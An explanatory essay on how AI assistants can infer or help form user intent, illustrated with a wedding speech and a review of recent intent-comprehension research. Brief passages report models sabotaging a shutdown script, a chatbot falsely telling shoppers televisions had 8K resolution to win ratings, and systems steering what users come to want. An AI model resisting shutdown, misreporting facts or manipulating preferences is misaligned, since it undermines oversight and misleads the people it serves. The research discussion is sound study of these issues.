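# Hidden Intent and Absent Intent: Inferring What a User Wants and Helping Them Decide

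## Hidden intent, absent intent and indifference

A request for help almost always leaves something out. A shopper may ask for running shoes without giving a size, or a library patron may name a subject but not the question behind it. The right way to fill in what's missing depends on whether the person knows what they want but hasn't said it, or hasn't decided yet. Librarians, economists and philosophers have worked on versions of this problem for decades. Designers of AI assistants now face it too, because people bring them open-ended tasks such as writing an essay or a speech.

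Take three people who each type the same words to an assistant: "a short speech for my sister's wedding".

Ana wants a five-minute speech with dry humour and the story of the boat, but she has not typed any of this. An earnest speech about sisterhood would disappoint her, and so would a funny one without the boat. Ben knows only that he has to give a speech. He has not decided whether to mention his and his sister's late father, and he cares a good deal about how that turns out. Cal needs a speech to read aloud and would be happy with any decent one.

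The *target* is the condition a result must meet to be what the user wants. Ana has *hidden intent*, because she has a target but has not stated it. Ben has *absent intent* about his father, because he has no target yet on that point but is not indifferent to it. Cal shows *indifference*, because he would accept any option, so an assistant has nothing to find out and he has nothing to decide. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive systems, makes the same distinctions but calls the three cases underexpressed, indeterminate and underconstrained, respectively.

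### What a good assistant does for each of them

With Ana, the job is to find out what she wants. Robert Taylor, who interviewed reference librarians for *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), recorded a case in which a patron wanted material on "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether he meant the spring terminals in jacks and plugs, then whether he meant soldered ones. He said no to both and explained that he meant the wrapped type. A few exchanges like this gave the librarian a picture of the part. Even the wrong guesses helped, because the patron could compare them with the particular part he had in mind.

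AI companies give their models advice that suits Ana well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, advises Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI (2025) likewise wants its assistant to notice which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and gives the example of a user who asks for a tidier desktop and loses every file on it.

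This advice helps Ben less, because he has not yet made a decision that the assistant could infer from his seven words. Asking him whether he wants his father in the speech mostly hands the problem back. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, likewise criticize assistants that ask users what tone they want when the users do not know. To help Ben decide, the assistant might write him two openings, one with his father and one without, or ask what worries him about each. Anthropic tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life, which rules out quietly deciding for Ben but still allows Claude to help him decide.

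For Cal, the assistant should pick a sensible option and proceed. *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots* (2025) describes a user who asks for cinema times and, when the chatbot asks which film, replies "whatever". The proposed system treats that as a real answer and fills in a reasonable default, since asking again would annoy the user.

Older booking systems had a way to record Cal's answer but not Ben's. Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre (2022) explain in *Do you follow me?* that such a system keeps a form with a slot for each constraint, such as the day or the price range. Besides ordinary values, a slot can hold "don't care", for a user with no preference, or "none", for a user who has not specified a goal. Cal gets "don't care". Ana and Ben both get "none", so the form doesn't show that Ana could answer and Ben can't.

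### Undecided is not the same as indifferent

Ben and Cal are also easy to confuse, since neither will name an option. Economists have long known about this difficulty. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts that Leonard Savage discussed in 1954 how hard it is to tell indifference from a missing preference.

One way to tell indifference from absent intent is to make one option slightly better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, should make it the better option. It seems not to, so the two were not equally good. In general, if A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equally good.

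The test works on wedding speeches. If Cal likes two drafts equally and one of them gets a better closing line, he should now choose that one. Ben would still be stuck if the version that mentions his father got a better closing line, because the closing line wasn't what made his choice hard.

Philosophers dispute what the argument establishes. Some think one career is better and the person doesn't know which. Others think "better" is vague, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The dispute is about the options and their value. The distinction here requires only that Ben's state differ from Cal's, which it does on all three views.

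The difference between Ben and Cal also affects whether a helper may toss a coin. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that someone who systematically randomises between options they cannot compare can lose money over a chain of such decisions. Suppose Ben has the improved speech about his father. A coin toss swaps it for the speech without his father, which he does not think is worse. A second toss swaps that for the unimproved speech about his father, which he also does not think is worse than the one it replaces. He now has a speech he likes less than his first. Cal cannot end up worse off this way, because he values his options equally. People do not trade wedding speeches in a series, and the simpler reason not to toss a coin for Ben is that he would mind the result.

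Indifference can still be common. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 laboratory subjects choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus, built from six pairs of gift cards. Subjects were paid from one randomly drawn menu, and anyone who had chosen everything on it got a random item, so choosing everything was safe only for someone who did not mind which item they got. The choices of 100 subjects were close to those of a person with consistent preferences. Of these subjects, 83% were indifferent between at least two of the options, and the average was more than three such ties. Gerasimou picked cards that all the subjects would probably like, which must have helped to produce ties. Still, an assistant that assumes there is a hidden preference behind every unmentioned detail will ask many pointless questions.

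### Three things that look like absent intent

Tacit knowledge is the case most easily mistaken for absent intent. Suppose Ana would recognise the humour she wants if she heard it, but can only describe it as "funny, but not jokey". She sounds as lost as Ben when asked to explain, but she can already tell a right speech from a wrong one and lacks only a description of what she wants. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this point: "We can know more than we can tell". Her intent is hidden in a stronger sense than before, because she herself can only partly put it into words, and the remedy is to let her recognise what she wants instead of describing it. *DimSteer* (2026) does this for writers by giving them controls for qualities, such as warmth or deference, that they may not have thought to name.

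Examples help Ben as well as Ana, which is why people confuse their cases. Ana checks a draft against what she already wants, while Ben uses it to decide what he wants. An observer can find it impossible to tell which is happening. Kim and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the neutral first draft, and can suggest only "a unique tone". The next draft is too emotional and the one after it too distant. Several turns later, the user realises they want emotional restraint with personal revelation. They may have had that taste from the start, or the drafts may have produced it. Kim and colleagues model it as there from the start, but acknowledge that some users may have no initial direction.

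A changed mind is a different case. Say Ana reads a draft with the boat story in it, decides that the story would embarrass her sister, and drops it. The draft met her target when she opened it, but then she replaced the target. Her helper has to notice and stop working toward the old one. Ben has nothing to revise. Sometimes circumstances force the change. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, some simulated users want a colour that is out of stock and must settle for another. Models of users tend to leave out changes of mind. Kim and colleagues assume that users never abandon an intent once they have discovered it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) makes the same simplification about preferences and flags it as a limitation.

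Users can also be uncertain about means. Ana may not know how many words fill five minutes, but this is a factual question that the assistant can answer without asking her. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) makes this a rule for customer-service agents, which should look up missing facts such as order numbers and policies, and ask the user only about a real preference or a choice among valid options.

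The rule is harder to apply when the user does not know what the options are. Someone who asks how renewable energy installations have developed since 2010 leaves the data and the method open. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) points out that such users often cannot specify them, because they do not know what data the system holds or what it can do with it, and that no clarifying question will help until the system shows them. The user's end may still be fixed, but a question about means can also reveal that it is not. A user who learns that one method counts installations and another adds up their capacity may find that they had never decided which they cared about.

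### Most requests are mixed

So far Ana, Ben and Cal have each stood for one condition, but real people are usually in several at once, on different points of the same request. Ben's speech must be short and must suit his sister's wedding. These are *settled requirements*, parts of the target that are fixed even though the rest is open. He may have others that he has not mentioned, such as no swearing in front of his grandmother, and on these he is like Ana. He may not care whether the thanks come first or last, and there he is like Cal. The question of his father is the only one he cares about but has not decided. Michael Bratman, the philosopher of action, considers it normal for intentions to commit a person to an end and leave details for later.

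*AcCoRD* describes a flight booking with a similar mixture. The traveller has forgotten to give dates, is flexible about layovers, has a budget that no flight meets, and will realise they need checked luggage only when they see an option that includes it.

Saracay and colleagues have the best direct evidence that the mixture is ordinary. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and took them through ten features, including price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference straight away, ask to see examples, or ask for a technical explanation. None answered all ten unaided. About 44% used all three responses, and the rest combined direct answers with either examples or explanations, but not both. Gender was the only feature that drew the same kind of response from everyone, so a designer could not have listed in advance what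 shoppers know and don't know.

The study is small and the purchase was imaginary. A request for examples also doesn't reveal whether the person is in Ana's position or Ben's. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples, but some may have been recognising a taste they already had while others were forming one. The study does support judging intent point by point rather than labelling the whole person. An assistant that labels Ben "undecided" and sends him a dozen speeches of every length and style has misread him nearly as badly as one that assumes he has decided everything.

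His wording will not reveal much either. Taylor noticed that people tend to ask a librarian their first question in confident, well-defined terms, even when it comes from an "ill-defined area of indecision".

The distinction matters because it determines what an assistant can be right about. Suppose it guesses that Ana wants a tender speech. The guess is false even before she reads the draft, and her old messages or one good question might have corrected it. Now suppose it guesses that Ben wants his father mentioned. No old message can settle that, because Ben has not settled it (unless a leaning he has never noticed already counts as a target, which is disputed). He may well decide next week to include his father. The draft will then suit him because of that decision, which the draft may have helped bring about. On the points Ben has settled, the assistant can infer what he wants just as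 it can for Ana, and a twenty-minute speech would be wrong. It can also predict or influence his choice about his father, but he does not yet have an intent on that point for it to get right.

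## How a failure is divided among specification, interpretation and sampling

Ana has a target, so a draft of her speech can miss it, and to do better next time she needs to know where things went wrong. A draft can fail because of how she puts what she wants into words, how the model interprets those words, or what it then writes.

*Misspecification* is the gap between the target and what the user wrote. Ana didn't mention the boat, so even a perfect reader would leave it out. The user can close the gap by saying more, either at the start or in reply to a clarifying question.

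*Misinterpretation* is the gap between what the request says and what the model takes it to ask for. If Ana does ask for dry humour and the model takes that to mean puns, her request was clear enough. The remedy is to improve the model's interpretation, perhaps by using a more capable model or having it restate the task before it starts.

*Sampling variance* is how much a model's answers vary when the same request is run repeatedly. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so one run may produce a lovely speech and the next a dull one. Ana can ask for several drafts and keep the best, or check each one before using it. She can also lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is.

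A set of personal notes published online shows how this three-way division developed. *Agentic systems interpret underspecified instructions* names only two sources of failure: requests that permit several readings, and randomness between runs. *Interpretation errors are failures of the interpreter* adds a third, cases where the request is clear and the model still gets it wrong. The index to the notes, *LLM interpretation errors*, lists all three as departures from "what the user intended" and warns that a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong fix. Adding instructions will not help a model that doesn't follow the ones it has, and lowering the temperature will not help if the request permits the unwanted answer, because the model may give that answer every time. Misspecification is a little broader than the first category in the notes, since a request can be clear and still ask for the wrong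 thing.

### Diagnosing a failure

Running a request many times does not reliably diagnose a failure. The answers can agree even when the request is incomplete, and they can differ for reasons other than an erratic model.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) compares models' answers to short programming tasks with their answers to underspecified versions of those tasks. The underspecified versions produced more varied programs on average. But for 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten runs produced programs that behaved identically. In those cases the model had settled on one reading, and nothing in the output showed that the task permitted others.

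Disagreement between runs can also mislead. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which models often sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down mid-task, which looked like self-preservation. When later researchers made the prompt say clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance largely disappeared. The original instructions had been ambiguous, and models had interpreted them differently in different runs.

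A more careful approach is to vary one thing at a time. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) tests each question in five paraphrases, then on five separately fine-tuned copies of the model, then in five randomly sampled runs of the same model. It treats disagreement among paraphrases as a sign that the question needs clarifying, disagreement among copies as a sign that the model lacks knowledge, and disagreement among runs as a reason to adjust the sampling. On trivia questions, disagreement among paraphrases best predicted mistakes by the larger of two models, while disagreement among runs best predicted mistakes by the smaller one. No method predicted mistakes well on school mathematics problems. The paper also cautions that the three sources overlap, because an ambiguous question makes repeated runs more varied, so the scores cannot be added into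 a total.

### Ana's speech in minutes

Mean squared error does add up, at least for numerical answers. Suppose Ana wants a five-minute speech. She asks for 500 words, thinking that is about right, but at 125 words a minute, 500 words last four minutes. The model's drafts last seven minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes.

Mean squared error is the average of the squared distance between answer and target. Each draft misses by an offset that all the drafts share, here two minutes, plus its own deviation from the average draft. These deviations average out to zero, so when the misses are squared and averaged, only two terms survive:

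mean squared error = (average answer − target)² + variance = (7 − 5)² + 2² = 8

The first term, the squared *bias*, covers two links of the chain. To separate them, put what the request says between the target and the average answer:

7 − 5 = (4 − 5) + (7 − 4) = −1 + 3

The misspecification is −1, because Ana's words ask for a minute less than she wants. The misinterpretation is +3, because the drafts run three minutes over what her words ask for. Squaring the sum gives 1 + 9 − 6, and adding the variance gives the whole account:

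1 + 9 − 6 + 4 = 8

The −6 is the cross term, twice the product of −1 and 3. It is negative because the two errors have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. Ana asks for too little and the model writes too much, so the drafts are closer to five minutes than they would be with the model's error alone.

As a result, fixing only one of the errors can make things worse. Suppose Ana learns how fast she speaks and asks for 625 words, which take her five minutes to say. If the model still overshoots by three minutes, its drafts will now average eight.

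| What changes | Average draft (minutes) | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ana's words convey five minutes | 8 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| The model follows her words | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Both of these | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Every draft is the same length | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Removing one of the two errors makes the failure worse when they have opposite signs and the one removed is less than twice the size of the other. Ana's error of one minute meets that condition and the model's error of three minutes does not, so it is safer to correct the model's error first. The cross term also means that nobody can say what percentage of the failure is due to misinterpretation, whose own term, 9, is larger than the total.

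Variance counts as error, but it helps someone who can choose among drafts. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 12% of drafts will fall within half a minute of the five minutes Ana wants, and ten drafts give her a 72% chance of getting at least one that close. She would have no chance if every draft lasted exactly seven minutes, however many she requested.

The extra three minutes count as misinterpretation in this sum, but the model may have interpreted "500 words" correctly and be bad at keeping count.

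### Separating misreading from inability

Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, try to keep these apart. They study one language model handing a task to another, and write the chain as

z∗ → m → Z_R → A_R

A sender who intends task z∗ sends a message m. The receiver R infers a task Z_R from it and then takes action A_R. The receiver has misread the message if Z_R falls outside Z∗, the set of all tasks equivalent to z∗. It has failed in execution if A_R scores below a set threshold. For example, a receiver asked "Who designed this building?" has misread the question if it answers with a profession, but has failed in execution if it understands the question and names the wrong person. Prospective interpretation risk is the probability of a misreading, given the message, the intended task, the context and the particular receiver. The sender wants to estimate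 this risk before sending the message.

Nobody can observe Z_R directly, so Yang and colleagues showed each message to the receiver in a separate call and asked it to pick the matching task from three options: the intended task, a similar but wrong one, and "None of these/unclear". In tests with five models and 6,629 questions, the models failed to pick the intended task between 1.7% and 10.7% of the time on the same messages. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, since most of the worst model's excess error was tied to the last position in the list. Showing a model the options may also change how it reads the message.

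Misreading accounted for only a small share of the failures on these factual questions. Yang and colleagues combined the two tests and found that in 56.4% of cases the model identified the task correctly and still gave a wrong answer. All the models ran at temperature zero, so little of this was sampling variance. A model that understands a task correctly can still fail because it lacks the knowledge or skill to do it.

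In the same study, a model rewrote messages to reduce misreading. On 1,579 questions, rewriting cut the misreading rate from 4.16% to 2.31%, while wrong answers fell only from 59.33% to 58.33%. In 97% of the changed messages, the model kept the question as it was and added a line stating the kind of output the sender wanted.

Saying more, the usual remedy for misspecification, therefore fixed errors that Yang and colleagues count as misinterpretation. This can happen because their measure compares the receiver's reading with the sender's intention, without considering what the message says. In Ana's case, it would combine the −1 and the +3. The results do not settle whether the original messages were unclear or the receivers read them poorly. Probably both were true, since some receivers did much better than others with identical wording.

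The equation z∗ = g(θ, x_S) fixes the target. The function g takes the task instance θ and the information x_S that the sender can see, and returns a single intended task. The set Z∗ is built around that task, so the definition of a misreading depends on it. In the experiments, a benchmark supplies z∗ for every question, so the sender never has to decide what it wants.

### Separating intent from wording

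Testing a model against a known task requires someone to write that task down. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, instead ask why a model's answers vary. Answers should change when people want different things and stay the same when people ask for the same thing in different words.

Let v be a numerical answer, scaled so that its total variance is 1. Let I be the user's intent and p the prompt that expresses it. E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The total then splits into three shares:

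- intent sensitivity = Var_I(E[v | I]), or how far the average answer moves when the intent changes
- articulation sensitivity = E_I[Var_p|I(E[v | p])], or how far the average answer moves when the wording changes and the intent does not
- model uncertainty = E[Var(v | p)], or the spread that remains when the same prompt is run repeatedly

The three shares sum to 1. A model that interprets its users' requests well should have a large specification share and an interpretation share close to zero. The right size for the sampling share depends on the task, because that share combines random sampling with the model's uncertainty and the openness of the question. For example, a request for a random joke should get varied answers.

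Kunievsky and Evans generated 24 estimation questions in each of five domains, including transport and personal finance. One question was how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour. Each question had 12 versions with different intents, such as the bicycle count on a weekday or in the evening. They made 10 paraphrases of each version by translating it through other languages and back into English. Two human annotators checked a sample of 200 paraphrases; one judged that 95% kept the original intent, and the other 91%. Five Llama and Gemma models then answered each prompt 25 times.

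Across the models, intent accounted for 38.5% of the variance, wording for 15.7% and the remainder for 45.8%. Intent's share was about 20% for the two small Llama models and about 50% for the three larger models. More parameters did not always help, since a Gemma model with 12 billion did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion. On some questions, one source accounted for most of the variance. On the bicycle question, the remainder accounted for 93% of the variance in the smallest Llama model's answers, which covered much the same range for every time of day. On a question about the hours a city department spends on event coordination, wording accounted for 69% of the variance in one model's answers, which clustered around 40 a month for some wordings and went well above 100 for others.

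The smaller models were less sensitive to wording, but their answers barely varied with intent either. Kunievsky and Evans therefore score models with an index that is high only when intent explains much of the total variance and explains more of it than wording does.

Taparia and colleagues treat the spread of answers across paraphrases as a sign that the question is ambiguous and that the user should clarify it. Kunievsky and Evans look at nearly the same spread but treat it as a failure of the model, because the paraphrases all mean the same thing. The spread alone is not enough to distinguish misspecification from misinterpretation. Someone has to judge whether a competent reader would have understood every version.

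Kunievsky and Evans also acknowledge that they measure consistency, not correctness. If a model adds three minutes to every speech, its variances do not change, so the +3 in Ana's sum would not show up. Her −1 would not show up either, because the experimenters write each prompt to match its intent.

Kunievsky and Evans assume a fixed target in their first definition, where a "ground-truth" function τ assigns exactly one intent to every prompt. But τ would have to assign the same intent to Ana, Ben and Cal, who all typed "a short speech for my sister's wedding". They make the same assumption in the formula for articulation sensitivity, where the subscript p|I means that the wording varies while the intent stays fixed. Kunievsky and Evans leave to future research how intent "emerges from preferences and evolves" as people interact with models.

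### Separating consistent errors from scattered ones

Ana's first equation, which splits error into squared bias and variance, has long been used in statistics. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply it to a question about AI risk: when a highly capable model fails, will it consistently pursue the wrong goal, or behave erratically with no particular goal? They call the first kind of failure bias and the second variance, and define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. For Ana's drafts, it is 4/8, or 0.5.

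They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on real software bugs and on questions about safety-relevant behaviour. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple choice they replaced squared distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

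error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y puts all the probability on the correct answer, f is the model's prediction on one run, and f̄ is a kind of average over runs. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The variance is not purely sampling variance, because the worked examples placed before each question also varied for the science and general-knowledge questions.

The clearest finding was that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error was variance. This held even within a single question. Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length, and the group with longer reasoning was markedly more incoherent and about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size,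 and that trend was noisy.

They also averaged several answers to the same question, which divided the variance by the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. If Ana averaged the lengths of four drafts, the variance would fall from 4 to 1, but the average would still be centred on seven minutes.

The findings on model size are in dispute. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data and found the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency, with larger models more consistent. Part of the difficulty is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model that makes fewer mistakes can still score as more incoherent if its remaining mistakes are scattered. A co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI* conceded, in a discussion under the critical post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, that "coherence" was a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would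 have been more precise. The finding about averaging is better supported because it also follows from the mathematics.

Hägele and colleagues then split the bias into two parts, much as Ana's 2 splits into −1 and +3. BIAS_SPEC is the gap between the objective the developers intended and the one they trained the model on. BIAS_MESA is the gap between that training objective and what the model does on average. They think BIAS_SPEC was negligible in their own tasks. But they worry that as more capable models reduce BIAS_MESA and the variance, BIAS_SPEC will dominate where developers specify objectives badly. In Ana's case, such a model would follow her words exactly and give her a four-minute speech every time.

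The target in this framework is y, or f(x) in the squared-error version, and it appears only in the bias term. For the software bugs, it is a list of ones, one for each test that the repaired program should pass. Hägele and colleagues state the assumption that "bias is only defined relative to a target". When they asked the models open-ended safety questions with no reference answer, they could report how much the answers varied but not how far off they were. In the discussion of the critical post, someone objected that a rock would be extremely coherent by this definition. A co-author replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody supplies an objective and a way to compare what the rock does with what it should have done.

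## What becomes of the division when the user has not decided

Ana's sum worked because she wanted a five-minute speech. Ben has not decided how long to speak, mainly because he has not decided whether to talk about his father. Give him the same model, whose drafts last seven minutes on average with a standard deviation of two, and the sum has a hole in it:

mean squared error = (7 − ?)² + 2²

If Ana refused to say how long a speech she wanted, there would still be a right length, but there isn't one yet for Ben because he hasn't decided.

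| Quantity | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 8 | undefined |
| Misspecification | −1 | undefined |
| Misinterpretation | +3 | +3, but only against what his words mean to other people |
| Variance | 4 | 4, but no longer an error |

Misspecification is a gap between what a user's words say and what he wants, so it doesn't apply where he hasn't decided what he wants. Ben left a lot out of his request, but on this point he had no preference to include.

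A model can still misinterpret the words of a user who has not decided what he wants. Suppose most people would take "a short speech" at a wedding to mean about four minutes, and the model's drafts run three minutes over that. Ben can fairly complain that the model ignored the word "short", but not that it misjudged the length he had in mind, because he had none. A test that compares the model's reading with the sender's intended task, as Yang and colleagues' does, would therefore give no result for him. The +3 is also less useful than it was, because cutting the drafts to four minutes would make them fit Ben's words better, but nobody can say whether it would bring them closer to what he wants.

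Variance is calculated from the drafts alone, so it is still 4. Hägele and colleagues could likewise measure it for safety questions that had no reference answer. The spread may even help Ben decide. Seeing a four-minute draft next to a nine-minute one could show him what he is choosing between, though ten drafts that differ only in their opening joke would not.

The obvious ways to restore a standard for Ben's drafts are to judge them only on what he has decided, to average over the targets he might come to have, and to wait and see what he chooses.

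### Judging only what Ben has settled

Say Ben's sister has given him a ten-minute slot, which is his one firm limit. Ten minutes is one and a half standard deviations above the average draft, so if the lengths follow a bell curve, about 6.7% of drafts run over. These drafts fail whatever he decides about his father, and the usual diagnosis applies to them. If Ben never mentioned the limit, he left out a requirement he had. If he mentioned it and the model treated it as a rough guide, the model misread him. Either way, another run will usually produce a draft that fits.

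*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital tasks, does something similar. At least three people agree on the criteria for each task, including ones the user would reasonably expect but does not state. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice about cold weather. The curators then try the criteria on sample results and revise them until valid alternatives pass. Under such a scheme, a speech that mentions Ben's father and one that leaves him out could both pass.

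This is the safest repair, but it leaves out the question Ben cares about most. It counts the other 93.3% of drafts as equally good, so an assistant that writes one version without mentioning the choice scores as well as one that offers him both.

The list of settled requirements can also change while someone is using it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people who needed criteria to grade language model outputs but had to start grading to find out what their criteria were. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted an old one to fit what the model was doing. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar shifts among both experts and lay users, and raises the question of how much people's criteria really changed and how much they were reacting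 to the particular outputs they saw.

Small changes like this can shift the score a lot. If Ben reads a draft aloud and decides that his limit is eight minutes after all, 31% of the same drafts now fail.

### Averaging over the targets he might come to have

Suppose Ben will end up wanting either four minutes, without his father, or nine minutes, with him. The drafts can be scored against each:

- if he comes to want nine minutes, the error is (7 − 9)² + 4 = 8
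- if he comes to want four minutes, the error is (7 − 4)² + 4 = 13

If the two are equally likely, the average is 10.5. Statistics already has a place for this kind of uncertainty. The full version of the bias-variance equation has a third term, *irreducible noise*, which covers the spread in the target itself. Hägele and colleagues assumed that it was zero, since their questions had fixed answers. Ben's possible targets average 6.5 minutes and lie 2.5 minutes either side of that, which gives the same total:

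(7 − 6.5)² + 4 + 2.5² = 10.5

So the total error is defined again, but it is a poor guide to helping Ben. An assistant gets the best score, 6.25, by making every draft exactly six and a half minutes long, a length he will not want in either case. Variety among the drafts might have helped him decide, but it again counts as error. An average like this suits someone who has to act before Ben makes up his mind, such as a planner who must fix the evening's timetable today, whereas Ben's assistant can usually wait for him to decide.

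The average also depends on the weights. The score is 9 if nine minutes has an 80% chance, and 12 if it has a 20% chance. Data on what other people chose for their speeches could supply the weights, but Ben's father matters to him for reasons that such data won't contain.

Ben's own choice is hard to forecast for a different reason: it may depend on what the assistant does next. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, treat a user's target at each step as a product of the whole interaction so far. They expect that similar users who see different sequences of proposals may end up with different targets, and they suggest ways to look for this effect but have not tested it. Kim and colleagues also accept that an assistant has more influence over what a user comes to want when the user starts with no direction.

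One way to keep the assistant's influence out of the weights is to base them on what the user would have come to want without it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards for judging AI systems that can change what their users want. One of them weights each possible preference by the chance that the person would have come to hold it if the AI had done nothing. The drawback is that this gives up on the AI helping people reach better preferences than they would have reached alone. Ben asked for help because he was stuck, so the choice he would have made while stuck may not be the right standard.

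The meaning of "without it" is also unclear. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also measures changes in preference against a baseline, but treats the right baseline as dependent on context. For an AI tutor, it might be what a human tutor would have done. For Ben, it could be an evening alone with a blank page or a long talk with a friend, and these might well lead him to different speeches.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a standard that needs no weights. It accepts a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, whatever preferences they could come to have. A seven-minute draft would pass if Ben would rather have it than no draft, whichever way he ends up leaning. But suppose he could come to find any public mention of his father unbearable, or could come to find leaving his father out just as bad. Then any draft might fail, and the assistant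 could do nothing for him. Carroll and colleagues found that only inaction passed in some of their own examples.

### Waiting to see what he chooses

The *hindsight target* is the user's final choice, used as the standard for judging earlier answers. It needs no weights, and it can work very well when the user had a requirement all along.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on a chatbot to learn what the products offered. Training chatbots on ratings given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction but left shoppers with worse results. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained on ratings given after shoppers had learned how their purchases turned out told the shopper that no television on offer met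 the requirement. Hindsight helped here because the requirement was fixed before the conversation began, and the chatbot could not change whether a television met it.

Ben's choice of length, however, depends on which drafts he sees. Suppose the model writes its usual drafts and the assistant picks a few to show him. If it shows him the long ones, he warms to the stories about his father and settles on nine minutes, and the model's error measured against that choice is 8. If it shows him the short ones, he settles on four minutes, and the error is 13. The model and its drafts are the same in both cases, but the standard changes because the process being judged helps to set it. Ram and colleagues make the same point about systems whose users choose from generated options: "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent."

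Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of predictions that affect what they predict. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. They split the error of a new system into its error under existing conditions and the change that comes from the system altering those conditions. If the existing practice is to show Ben short drafts and the new one is to show him long drafts, the split is

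8 = 13 + (8 − 13)

The 13 is the distance between the drafts and the choice he would have made under the old practice. The −5 comes entirely from moving his choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to get a low error, *learning* (fitting the target better) and *steering* (moving the target). The final score alone does not show which one happened.

In the extreme case, an assistant writes only nine-minute speeches, Ben comes to want nine minutes, and the error is zero. An assistant that writes only four-minute speeches and leads him to want four also has zero error. Each looks perfect when judged on evidence it helped create, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers.

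Carroll and colleagues warn that judging an AI by the user's final preferences gives it "carte blanche" to influence them. In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob, who would never want to see conspiracy theories, into a conspiracy theorist who would always want to see them. Judged by his final preferences, converting him is the system's best action. They call such a case *normatively ambiguous* because no course of action is best by every preference Bob could come to have. Ben's case has the same structure, though it is less troubling because either speech could be a good one.

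Asking Ben afterwards whether he is happy does not solve this problem. Elizabeth Harman (2009) wrote about this way of justifying a choice, "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Ben may be sincerely glad that he spoke for nine minutes, but he might have been just as glad to have spoken for four.

The hindsight target is more trustworthy when different reasonable ways of helping would have led to the same choice. If Ben would have settled on nine minutes whichever drafts he saw, then 8 is a fair score (though some would say he must have had a hidden preference all along). Nobody can check this for Ben alone, because he makes the choice only once. Researchers could estimate how much the drafts affect choices by randomly showing different ones to many users. They could also judge the assistant's help instead of the speech Ben ended up with, but they would need separate standards for good help.

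### What a study of coding agents can and cannot record

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to deal with missing targets in practice in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the largest study of how people's requests to AI agents go wrong. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects in which developers worked with AI coding agents. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and recorded every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted and the developer visibly objected. A second pass discarded records that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896.

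The model's instructions tell it to record no misalignment when there is no instruction or expressed intent to compare the agent's work with. Tang and colleagues wrote this rule mainly to exclude work that agents start on their own initiative, but it also applies to a developer who, like Ben, has not yet decided something. They left out preferences and desires for the related reason that chat logs don't provide reliable evidence of them. Both decisions are sensible, since a guess about what someone privately wanted would be worth little.

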